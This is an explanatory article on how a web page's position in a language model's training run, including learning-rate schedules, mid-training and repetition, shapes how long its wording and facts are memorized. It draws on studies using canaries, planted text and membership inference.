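# How a document's position in a language model's training schedule changes its lasting effect

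## How a training run is ordered

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, usually billions of numbers that start out random. Developers train the model by running text through it in batches and adjusting the weights slightly after each one, so the text has an order. A page may come up in the first hour or weeks later, shortly before training stops, and its lasting effect may differ depending on when it appears. Text from late in training generally influences the finished model more, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in passing in *Position*. There are exceptions, but many developers now save selected text for a final stage.

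People who write web pages choose the content and wording, but they don't control when a page enters training. That depends on the developers' files and often on a random number.

### One page's way through a run

The example document here is a web page of about 1,130 tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. That is the average length in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages with 8.0 million documents and 9.05 billion tokens, according to *YuriiFormer* (2026). The example training run is from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published its data and settings in full in *Olmo 3*. The numbers below are for the smaller model, which has 7 billion weights.

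The page first has to get into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filtering by length, repetition, language and other criteria left 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Software then turns the remaining pages into tokens, joins them end to end with a marker between documents, and cuts the result into sequences of equal length, sometimes in the middle of a page. Olmo 3's sequences have 8,192 tokens, enough for about seven pages of this size.

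The next step varies between developers. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) kept the dataset's original order. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) shuffled all the sequences once, with a fixed random seed, before training. For the mid-training stage of the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues trained on the same text in two runs, each with a different random order, and averaged the resulting weights, which makes the final model depend less on either order.

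When the page's turn comes, it sits in a batch of 512 sequences, or 4.2 million tokens, of which it makes up about one part in 3,700. The model assigns a probability to every token in the batch, given the tokens before it in the same sequence. The loss measures how poor those predictions were:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token *i* | the tokens before it)

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token in a batch. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 has a loss of 10.8. If it gives each correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. The training software uses the loss to compute a gradient, which shows the direction to change each weight to lower the loss on that batch. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, then adjusts all the weights slightly in a single update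 called a training step.

A model usually trains on each page only once. The smaller Olmo 3 model, for example, made one complete pass, called an epoch, through its pretraining mixture. When developers train for several epochs, each page has several positions in the schedule. A page can also recur within one epoch, as in Olmo 3, where Ettinger and colleagues deliberately repeated some of the higher-quality text.

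At 4.2 million tokens a step, 5.93 trillion tokens take about 1.4 million steps. If our page fell halfway through, about 700,000 more pretraining steps followed it. Nearly all of them were computed from unrelated text, and each updated the same weights. A page placed late in the schedule might never be used. Ettinger and colleagues stopped pretraining the larger model at 5.5 trillion of a planned 5.93 trillion tokens, which left out about the last 7% of the planned pass.

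### How far each step moves the weights

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Nearly all runs begin with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from zero to its peak, because large steps from random weights make training unstable. Olmo 3's warm-up took 2,000 steps, just over 0.1% of pretraining. After the warm-up, the rate commonly follows one of three schedules.

A cosine schedule falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again towards the end. With *p* as the fraction of the run completed since warm-up, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives it as

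rate = min + ½ (max − min)(1 + cos π*p*)

A linear schedule lowers the learning rate in a straight line, often to zero. Warmup-stable-decay, the newest of these schedules, holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a closing phase. The table shows the rate applied to a page at a given point in the run under each schedule, as a share of the peak rate. It leaves out the warm-up and uses a closing phase of one-fifth of the run as an example.

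| Point in the run | Cosine to 10% of peak | Linear to zero | Constant, then decay over the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 87% | 75% | 100% |
| Halfway | 55% | 50% | 100% |
| Three quarters | 23% | 25% | 100% |
| Nine tenths | 12% | 10% | 50% |
| End | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Cosine decay to a tenth of the peak rate was the standard for years. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, list GPT-3, Chinchilla and the first two generations of Llama among the models that used it. In their own experiments, straight-line decay to zero worked better. With it, a model of 610 million weights reached a lower loss on 80 tokens per weight than it reached on 200 with decay to a tenth. They attribute this to high rates early on, which move the weights away from their random start, and low rates later, which average out the noise of individual batches. Large projects have moved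 towards the constant-then-decay shape, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), largely because developers can start the decay whenever they like. The constant phase often lasts weeks or months.

It is not settled whether the learning rate should fall at all. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion weights without lowering the rate. As expected, these models ended pretraining with a higher loss than models trained on any of the usual schedules. After fine-tuning on example conversations, however, they scored higher than the best alternative, by 0.3 and 1.1 points on an average of three benchmarks. The margins are small, but they suggest that developers who choose a schedule by its pretraining loss may be choosing the wrong one.

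In a run with a cosine learning-rate schedule, a document near the end moves the weights about a tenth as far as one near the start, which ought to favour early documents. But later training should disturb a late document's effect less, because far fewer steps follow it and those steps are small too. Weight decay also works against early documents, because it shrinks most or all of the weights by a tiny fraction at each step.

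### From pretraining to post-training

A training run has stages that use different kinds of text. Pretraining uses the broad mixture, mostly web pages. Mid-training comes next, between pretraining and fine-tuning for particular tasks, according to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025). *ReMiT* (2026) describes two changes that usually happen together at this point: the data shift from general web text to a smaller, curated mixture, and the learning rate drops quickly to near zero. The drop is called annealing, and many developers use that word for the whole stage. Some add a stage of long documents so that the model can handle longer inputs. The model produced by these stages is called the base model.

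For the smaller Olmo 3 model the stages looked like this, with the step counts worked out from the token totals and batch sizes.

| Stage | Tokens | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 1,414,000 | rises to 0.0003, falls to 0.00003 |
| Mid-training | 100 billion | 48,000 | 0.00021, falls to zero |
| Long documents | 50 billion | 12,000 | rises to 0.00021, falls to zero |

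Pretraining accounts for over 97% of the tokens. The last column shows that Olmo 3's learning rate jumped back up about sevenfold when mid-training began. According to Yano and colleagues, it is common to start mid-training at the rate where pretraining ended and lower it from there. Because of the jump, a page in the first batch of mid-training moved the weights much further than one in the last batch of pretraining, a single step earlier.

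Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It typically includes fine-tuning on example conversations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training rewards the good ones. It uses few ordinary web pages, but it changes the same weights, so it also counts as later training for every page in the run.

### What a page can leave behind

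Suppose the page is a local historian's account of a footbridge that gives the year the bridge opened and names a source for every date. Training on the page could leave at least three kinds of trace in the model.

The easiest lasting effect to define is verbatim wording. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects the definitions in use, and the most common test gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. The page may also leave a fact, so that the model gives the right year when someone asks in quite different words when the bridge opened. Finally, the page may make the model very slightly more likely to name sources for dates. One page can hardly change this tendency detectably, though a million pages that also name sources might.

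It is hard to know which page a model learned a fact or tendency from, since other pages may contain the same information. The clearest way to define a page's trace is therefore to compare a model trained with the page to one trained without it. Retraining a model for every page would take far too much compute, so researchers leave out whole subsets of the data and compare a small number of models.

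These traces can fade at different rates because later training may reinforce some more than others. The exact wording exists only on this page and its copies, so little in later training reinforces it. The opening year may appear again in a newspaper archive or an encyclopedia. Any page that names its sources reinforces the habit of naming them, and developers can deliberately strengthen or suppress that habit in post-training.

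There is more evidence about wording than about the other kinds of trace. Xiong and colleagues report several studies in which models tended to lose examples from early in training unless the examples were repeated. For tendencies, Biderman and colleagues cite work by Ghate and colleagues (2025), which suggests that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning. That bias came from pretraining as a whole, so the result doesn't establish that any single page has a lasting effect. Neither finding compares the three kinds of trace.

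### Forgetting a task and forgetting a page

Long before there were large language models, researchers knew that neural networks lose old learning. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the classic demonstration, from 1989. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it only on the sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's loss catastrophic interference, though it is now more often called catastrophic forgetting.

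This happens because the network stores everything in one shared set of weights, and training on the twos sums does nothing to keep those weights at the values the ones sums need. Later work covered in French's review found that a network that appears to have lost its old material completely can sometimes relearn it very quickly, so a score of zero does not prove that no trace is left, though in other cases the loss goes deeper. The review also reports that in subjects with a lot of internal regularity, training on a random sample beforehand eliminated the interference, apparently because new examples then resembled what the network had already learned.

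Forgetting a page differs from forgetting a task because language has a lot of regularity and a shuffled pretraining run is one long random sample of it. McCloskey and Cohen's network was no longer trained on ones sums at all. A language model in the middle of pretraining is still trained on English, arithmetic and accounts of bridges, so later batches reinforce whatever our page has in common with other text, but not what is unique to the page.

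In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues looked for this smaller kind of forgetting in image classifiers. They treated each batch as a miniature task and counted a forgetting event whenever the network classified an image correctly at one appearance and incorrectly at the next. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images never had a forgetting event once learned, in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, 31.3% never did. When they gave a random fifth of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, none of those images stayed learned throughout. They also split 10,000 photographs randomly into two halves and alternated training between them. The network lost some accuracy on whichever half it was not training on, although both came from the same source. So interference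 can occur without a change of task, and it most affects examples that have little in common with the rest.

The method does not carry over directly to language models. Those networks went through their images many times, and the count requires examples to repeat. A web page usually appears only once in a one-epoch run, so there is no later appearance at which to check it. A language model's run also includes shifts closer to McCloskey and Cohen's case, since the kind of text changes at the start of mid-training and again at post-training.

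Early attempts to detect an effect of training order on verbatim memorization in language models found none. Biderman and colleagues report that the developers of Pythia, a set of models built for studying training, predicted in 2023 that models would more readily memorize text seen late in training. They add that the developers found no such effect, but later work with better methods supported the prediction. In 2025, Xiong and colleagues still listed the effect of order among their open questions.

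The historian with the footbridge page can rewrite it but cannot move it to a later batch, because somebody else chose its position. The question is how much that position affects the wording, facts or tendencies from the page that remain in the finished model.

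## Measuring how memorized text fades

To measure fading, researchers need to test whether a text has left a trace in the model and repeat the test as training moves on to other text. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, took such a test from privacy research, where an attack is a procedure for working out from a trained model what its training data contained. They count an example as forgotten if, *k* steps after its last use in training, an attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. For a yes-or-no attack, that rate might be 50%, the rate of a coin toss.

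The definition depends on the attack, so an example can count as forgotten even when a better attack would still find it. An example that the model never memorized also counts as forgotten immediately.

### Planting examples and watching them fade

For image classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues used membership inference, an attack that estimates whether an example was in the training data. It relies mainly on the model's loss on the example, which is usually lower if the model trained on it. Some examples have a low loss even if the model never trained on them, so the attack also adjusts for each example's difficulty.

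For speech and language models they used canaries, which are artificial passages inserted into the training data. They pick each canary at random from a large set of possible ones. After training, they rank the whole set by the model's loss and see where the inserted canary falls:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted canary)

With about a million possible canaries, one that ranks first has an exposure of 20 bits, while one that ranks in the middle has 1 bit, the level expected from guessing. Each bit lost doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs.

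They inserted the examples in two ways. POISON mixes them into the training data from the beginning and removes them after a set number of steps, much as fine-tuning follows pretraining on different text. INJECT trains on them only in one chosen step and uses the unmodified data before and after. INJECT is closer to the case of the footbridge page, which appears once in the middle of unrelated text.

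The clearest decline was in a speech recognition model. It trained for 50,000 steps with 20 copies of each canary in its data, then continued without them. Exposure fell from 14.0 bits to 5.6 in the next 10,000 steps, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2 bits, only slightly above the level for unseen canaries.

The language model was small, with 110 million weights, and made a single pass over web text. Jagielski and colleagues injected one batch of 4,096 canaries made of random tokens, with between 1 and 100 copies of each. Exposure reached about 2 bits and returned to the guessing level within 10,000 steps. A canary at 2 bits is only at the edge of the top quarter of the ranking, so the model never memorized the canaries well. The result is therefore weak evidence of how fast a language model loses a passage it has memorized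 well.

Repetition and the difficulty of the example affected the speed of forgetting most. When an image had ten copies, the attack's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) took about 20,000 steps to drop below 70%. Even then, it was higher than the precision for an image with one copy 200 steps after the model saw it. Images that are hard for a fully trained model to classify were also forgotten more slowly than easy ones.

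Examples seen later in training do not always leave a longer-lasting trace, because the learning rate also matters. The image classifier's schedule cut the rate to a tenth partway through training. Examples injected just before the cut lasted significantly longer than those injected just after it, because they had moved the weights in steps ten times as large as the steps that followed.

Model size made little difference to the image classifiers, perhaps because even the smallest was large enough to memorize a lot. But *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), which measures language models' exact reproduction of training text, reports that larger models memorize faster and tend to forget less.

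### Why unrelated text buries a trace

Jagielski and colleagues showed that forgetting is not inevitable by constructing a counterexample with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into a fixed number of groups. Their data had three natural clusters, but they allowed only two groups, so the algorithm had to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. A single outlier in the early data determined which neighbour. Later data never reversed the result, and an attack could tell with 97% accuracy whether the early data had included the outlier.

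Neural networks usually do forget, and Jagielski and colleagues trace this to the randomness of the data that comes afterwards. They prove it for a much simpler task, estimating the average of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution by gradient descent. Two runs start from the same guess. In the first step one run trains on an example *v* and the other on its opposite, −*v*. Both then take *k* steps on examples drawn at random from the distribution. The theorem limits how different the two results can be:

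D ≤ (2α/*k*) · *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*

D is the Rényi divergence, which measures how easily an observer could tell which run produced a given result, and α is one of its settings. Σ describes the spread of the data, so the last factor is large when *v* is unusual. Unusual examples and repeated copies both make the initial difference larger.

The limit includes the factor 1/*k* because each step pulls the estimate towards the newest example and shrinks the contributions of all earlier ones. After *k* steps, the estimate contains a remnant of *v* and remnants of *k* random examples, each of which has shrunk fewer times than *v* has. An observer who doesn't know those examples has to pick out *v*'s contribution among *k* others that all carry more weight. Doubling the number of later steps therefore halves the limit. The limit is also loose, because at any fixed learning rate the remnant of *v* eventually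 fades much faster than 1/*k*.

An attacker who has the starting weights, the full training data and the order of the batches can account for the effect of later examples. They can rerun the training with and without the example they are testing for and check which result matches the model. The two results are never exactly equal, so the trace stays detectable however long training continues. Jagielski and colleagues tried this with a simple image classifier and identified examples from the fifth epoch with 97% accuracy after 95 epochs. They attributed the errors to small random differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

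In this sense, a page's update may remain in the weights long after the page counts as forgotten. But someone who asks the finished model about the footbridge can't rerun the training, so the update is lost to them. A language model is also far more complicated than an average, and Jagielski and colleagues offer the theorem as intuition for their experiments, without claiming that its assumptions hold in practice.

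### The same text in different quarters of a run

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted more realistic text in the training data of larger language models. They used passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs, and questions from standard tests. They chose at random how many copies of each text to insert, from none to 256, and placed each copy whole between two ordinary documents. They also removed 7,540 training documents that overlapped with the planted text. The texts with no copies serve as a comparison, to distinguish memorized passages from ones that are simply easy to predict.

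One experiment on timing used six models of 1 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Two models received the planted text in only one half of training, and the other four in only one quarter. When the text came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized it. Checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, showed that models could lose the text once it stopped appearing in the training data. When the text came in the last quarter, the finished model memorized more of it, and could reproduce more, than a model that had received the same text throughout training.

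Putting all the copies in the last quarter of training also puts them closer together, which might help the model memorize them. But the copies in the first quarter were just as close together and had no lasting effect that the tests could detect, so position explains much of the difference. This is the most direct evidence available, because the text stayed the same and only its place in the run changed.

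The amount of other training text also affects memorization. Wei and colleagues trained models with 8 billion weights on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same planted text in both. For a given number of copies, the model with more training data memorized less on nearly all the tests, an effect they call dilution. If a passage has 16 copies, the average gap between them is about 6 billion tokens in the smaller dataset and about 31 billion in the larger one, which leaves much more time for forgetting.

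To check whether the many kinds of planted text had interfered with one another, Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with planted text from only one area: copyright, privacy or test questions. The results closely matched those of the model that had received all the planted text.

They advise developers to place sensitive text early in training and to train on more data overall. A writer who wants a model to retain a page would want it placed late, with less training data overall.

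These tests detect only the kinds of memorization they are designed to measure. Wei and colleagues recovered personal details from biographies far more easily when they already knew most of the other details than when they had only the name. They also trained models on paraphrased biographies, with no repeated wording to memorize, and could still recover the details. A model can therefore retain a passage's facts without its exact wording. They describe their results as lower limits on what the models memorized.

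### Text in the final phase of a full-scale run

The Hubble models are small by current standards, and the final quarter of their training used the same kind of web text as the rest. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, a short 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examines a real annealing phase, which it calls the cooldown. The model was the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Text from the cooldown was significantly easier to extract than text from earlier in training, even though the model was trained on it fewer times.

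That result fits a strong recency effect, but it is weaker evidence about position than the Hubble experiment because nobody assigned text to the two phases at random. Text chosen for a cooldown may be easier to memorize for reasons other than its position.

The paper also reports that loss can be a misleading measure of how much training text an outsider could extract from a model. Models made by averaging the weights of several others, such as the larger Olmo 3, had losses that suggested less overfitting, meaning less dependence on the exact training text. Yet they often reproduced more training text than any of the models that were averaged.

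### Measuring fading without planting anything

Planting text requires a new training run. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured fading in existing models with difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It compares passages from one part of the training run with passages that the model never trained on:

memorization = (improvement on the trained passages) − (improvement on the untrained passages)

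Improvement here means the rise in the model's log-probability for a passage from just before training on the first group to some later checkpoint. If it rises by 10 for the first group and by 7 for the other, general improvement at predicting text accounts for 7 of the 10, and training on the first group accounts for the remaining 3. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without that training, which is reasonable because the data is shuffled.

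Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models trained on text without duplicate documents. They sampled 100 passages from every 1,000 steps of the first epoch, which took 95,000 steps. They then estimated memorization of each sample at every later checkpoint. They call the resulting grid a memorization profile.

The immediate effect of training on a sample was stronger early in the run than late, and it rose and fell with the learning rate. Each sample's effect then declined for about 25,000 steps before levelling off. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the method detected no lasting effect in the smallest, which had 70 million weights. By the end of the epoch, many samples had no statistically significant effect, and the most recent samples had the strongest.

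The trace levels off above zero when averaged over many samples, even though many of them show no significant effect. Averaging can reveal an effect too small to see in 100 passages, so a result that is not significant may mean a faint trace as easily as none.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the whole pattern, since large early steps store more of the current text and also overwrite more of what was learned before. The ability to absorb text may also have its own peak, as Biderman and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models learned new text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training. A page seen then might be memorized more strongly at first than a page seen near the end, but less strongly by the time training finishes.

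The main weakness of a memorization profile is that it describes groups of passages. It can't show whether the model memorized all 100 passages in a group weakly or a few of them strongly, and it can't measure memorization of a single web page.

### Why an earlier test found no effect of order

*Pythia* (2023) tested for word-for-word memorization and found no effect of training order. The developers gave the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 32. They counted the successes in each batch of 512 sequences. If memorized sequences are spread evenly through the run, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a constant average rate. The counts fitted it extremely well, whether or not the developers had removed duplicate documents.

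They concluded that moving a text to the beginning or end of training would not keep a model from memorizing it. They still suggested putting worrying text at the beginning, so that developers could notice the problem before the run ended.

The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison ignores when each count occurred. Suppose the average rose steadily from 4.5 memorized sequences per batch at the start to 5.5 at the end, an increase of 22%. The variance of the counts would be about 5.08, against 5 for a constant rate, a difference that hardly anyone would notice in a plot.

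The passages that pass the test may also be ones for which position matters least. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, note that most of what Pythia models reproduce word for word has many copies in the training data. They simulated training steps at saved checkpoints to see how other text affects memorized passages. For passages with more than five copies, other text tended to undo the memorization, which suggests that further copies keep restoring it. The position of any one copy would then matter little. Other text hardly disturbed memorized passages with five copies or fewer, so those would survive from almost any position. Eichin and colleagues examined only 32 passages of each kind, so this explanation is only plausible.

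Lesci and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the *Pythia* result may differ from theirs because of the measure and the statistics used. In their view, word-for-word reproduction is too coarse a measure because it detects only the few passages that a model knows almost perfectly and misses small changes in all the others.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide a good test of this reply in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, although their aim was to determine whether one model derives from another. (A palimpsest is a parchment with traces of older writing under the new.) They took up to a million 64-token passages from a model's training data and compared the probability the model gave each passage with its place in the training order. This resembles a re-evaluation curve, which plots a finished model's loss on each batch against when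 the batch appeared in training.

Pythia and several generations of OLMo tended to assign higher probabilities to passages that came later in training. The correlation between training order and probability was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match. Even at 0.1, order accounts for only about 1% of the variation between passages. But with so many passages, the correlation was extremely unlikely to be due to chance. As expected, the probabilities from a Pythia model trained separately on a different order showed almost no correlation with the first model's order.

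This faint record of the order is surprisingly durable. Kuditipudi and colleagues found it in 25 of 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia, each time with a probability of one in a hundred million or less that chance would produce the result. They could still detect the order of one OLMo model's first epoch after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens. They also found strong evidence that a widely used Pythia model had trained on a different dataset from the one in its documentation.

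The reply is right that the word-for-word test missed a real effect in these models. But such tests can sometimes detect timing, as they did for text that the last-quarter Hubble model and the OLMo-2 cooldown models could reproduce. For ordinary passages in a shuffled run, the effect is so small that the *Pythia* developers were not far wrong in practice.

### What a word-for-word test can miss

A single wrong token makes a passage fail the test. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would get all 32 right only 19% of the time. Eichin and colleagues retested sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorized by Pythia models, and between 10% and 20% of them failed. Only a small fraction of the tokens were wrong, probably because of slight numerical differences between computer set-ups.

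Testing for word-for-word reproduction also detects memorization late. Eichin and colleagues followed a Pythia model with 1 billion weights through its 143,000 training steps. By step 10,000, its top prediction was already correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the passages it would eventually reproduce, almost twice the share for comparison passages. In one of the Hubble models with 8 billion weights, four copies of a Wikipedia passage produced a detectable difference in loss, but a difference in word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16 copies.

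The wording of the prompt and the way the model's answer is chosen also affect the result. Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which the chance of exact reproduction rose by orders of magnitude as sequences grew from 50 to 950 tokens, so 32 tokens may be too few to make a model reproduce a passage. They also cite work in which random sampling nearly doubled the leakage compared with always taking the most likely token. Some passages that a model seems to have lost at one checkpoint reappear at a later one, even without further training on them.

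Tests can also overcount memorized text, because a model can continue a list of numbers or a repeated phrase correctly without having memorized it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) classes such cases as reconstruction, and reports that they increased suddenly about 86% of the way through training in the largest Pythia model. Researchers who counted them as memorized text could mistake a growing ability to continue patterns for a change in what the model has memorized.

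A page that appears only once is hard to measure in any of these ways. When Wei and colleagues tried standard membership tests on their largest Hubble model, the scores for texts with one copy were between 0.52 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 256 copies, they were between 0.95 and 1. So the historian probably could not tell from the finished model whether it had trained on the footbridge page, let alone when. A single copy can still have an effect, though. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the standard benchmarks.

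## Why some passages and facts outlast others

The effects of two pages in the same training batch can last for very different lengths of time. Extra copies of a page make its effect fade more slowly, as the canary and Hubble experiments showed. The spacing of those copies, the batch size and the predictability of the text also affect how quickly it fades.

### What happens after a model reads a new fact

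Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learned and forgot individual facts. They had GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so the model could not have read about them before. They then resumed pretraining an early OLMo model with 7 billion weights from three checkpoints, taken at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They used ordinary pretraining data, but replaced a small part of some batches with the descriptions. A third of the descriptions appeared once, a third appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart, and the rest appeared ten times in different wording. Ordinary pretraining then continued for another 1,500 steps.

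Each description came with 15 unfinished sentences, and the model was scored on the log-probability it gave to each missing ending. Five sentences came word for word from the description, five paraphrased it, and five required the model to combine several statements from the description. For the footbridge page, the three types might be the historian's sentence about the opening, a rewording of it, and a sentence about how old the bridge was when a flood damaged it.

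An encounter with a description raised the log-probability immediately. The rise continued for several steps, because the optimizer uses a running average of recent gradients, and then the log-probability fell again. Chang and colleagues measured how much of the gain was left some number of steps after the peak:

retained share = (log-probability now − log-probability before the first encounter) / (log-probability at the peak − log-probability before the first encounter)

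A share of 1 means that the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means that it is back where it started.

The gain was largest for the exact sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. It was also larger in the 7-billion-weight model than in the 1-billion-weight model. But the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per encounter than the one at 170 billion, even when both trained at the same learning rate. Chang and colleagues suggest that more pretraining data helps because it exposes the model to more facts more often, and that the model's ability to learn a fact hardly changes.

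The retained share fell in roughly a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps. Every tenfold increase in steps therefore cost the same share of the gain:

change in retained share = −*a* · log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁)

At the middle checkpoint, the decay constant *a* was 0.25 for exact sentences after ten identical copies, so the model lost a quarter of its gain between 10 and 100 steps after the peak and another quarter between 100 and 1,000. Because the gain is measured in log-probability, the probability itself follows a power law in the number of steps. *FOREVER* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a small model forgot earlier tasks about seven times as fast at first as later.

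Varying the wording usually slowed the fading. At the middle checkpoint, it lowered the constant from 0.25 to 0.21 for exact sentences and from 0.20 to 0.15 for those that combined statements. Identical copies produced larger jumps, but both groups ended the experiment at about the same level. Chang and colleagues offer this as one reason why removing duplicates improves models, since identical copies strengthen the exact wording more than the fact. A model trained on ten differently worded accounts of the footbridge would probably give the opening year about as reliably as one trained on ten copies of a single account, and its answer would depend less on the question's phrasing.

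### The interval at which a fact builds up

Chang and colleagues extended their straight lines to estimate when the gain would be completely lost. For exact sentences at the middle checkpoint, the estimate was about 105 billion tokens (10^11.02), or 25,000 steps. They infer a learnability threshold, the longest interval between encounters at which a model can still learn a fact. If the fact returns within that interval, part of the previous gain remains, so the gains build up until the model can produce the fact. With longer gaps, each encounter starts from nothing, however long training lasts.

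With these figures, the share left after *t* steps is

retained share = 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000/*t*)

The table applies this to the pretraining of the smaller Olmo 3 model, which used the same batch size. The last column assumes that the gains from separate encounters add up and fade independently. The experiment gives this assumption some support, because the jumps stayed about the same size from the second encounter to the tenth.

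| Steps between encounters | Tokens between encounters | Encounters in the whole run | Share of the last gain left | Total left from all earlier encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.05 billion | about 5,700 | 50% | 10.5 times one gain |
| 2,500 | 10.5 billion | about 570 | 25% | 0.86 times one gain |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | about 57 | 0% | 0 |

The build-up levels off in every row because anything older than 25,000 steps no longer counts. The change at the threshold is also gradual. A fact that returns every 20,000 steps is on the learnable side, but only about 2% of its last gain would be left each time it returned. The footbridge's opening year, if it appeared on three or four pages in the whole run, would be far beyond the threshold.

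These numbers are rough. The measurements stopped 1,500 steps after the last encounter, so the zero point lies about 17 times further out than anything Chang and colleagues observed. Small differences between the fitted lines move it a long way, and their estimates for this model range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. They also measured the fading after ten encounters, when most of the gains were already past their steepest decline. The gain from a single encounter may fade faster. They tested only probabilities and didn't check whether the model would produce the fact when asked.

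Other work suggests that the decline flattens before the trace disappears. Lesci and colleagues found in their memorization profiles that the average trace levelled off above zero, and Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first epoch long after that epoch had ended. If a faint trace survives, a later encounter can build on it even after a long gap, though the trace may be too weak for the model to answer a question about the bridge.

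The threshold also depends on batch size. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each description made up a larger part of its batch and produced a larger jump. But the decay constant rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and the estimated zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. They conclude that large batches help a model retain facts. Most of the 37-fold drop in the zero point comes from counting in tokens, because the smaller batch means 16 times as many updates over the same text. In steps, the zero point fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. The researchers also left the learning rate unchanged, so the weights could move further over the same amount of text than with large batches.

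### How long ordinary text keeps an advantage

Developers with little high-quality text want to know when it is worth repeating. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for a retention window, the stretch of training during which a model still has a lower loss on text it has read than on new text. They trained a model with 100 million weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, at a constant learning rate and without repeating any text. At several checkpoints, they compared its loss on earlier training text with its loss on text it hadn't reached yet.

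The advantage was greatest for text the model had read about 150 million tokens earlier. Most of the advantage was gone after 1 to 5 billion tokens. The curves for checkpoints from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens overlapped completely, which agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that a model further into pretraining doesn't retain facts better at the same learning rate.

The window of 1 to 5 billion tokens and the much higher threshold of 105 billion mark different points. By the formula above, about a third of the gain would remain after 5 billion tokens. The OLMo model was also 70 times larger and was trained on each description ten times.

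Zuo and colleagues mixed 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics problems with varying amounts of web text and trained a model on each mixture many times in the same order, so the length of one pass set the interval before a problem returned. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose, then fell as the model began to overfit. It peaked after about 30 passes when each pass was 0.85 billion tokens long, after about 125 at 0.95 billion, and after about 175 at 1.6 billion. Doubling the length to 3.2 billion made little difference. All of these peaks came well after the four or so passes at which developers often stop.

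Spacing is probably only part of the explanation. Going from 0.85 to 0.95 billion tokens makes the interval only 12% longer, but it raises the share of web text from 6% to 16%. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture and the interval changed together. They also found that a mixture with 6% web text did much better than mathematics alone at almost the same interval.

Such a window is an average over whole texts, and individual passages differ. *When to Review* (2026), which adapts a flashcard-scheduling method to language models, notes that some examples stay stable after one review while others drift quickly. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) showed that averages can also hide the loss of particular facts.

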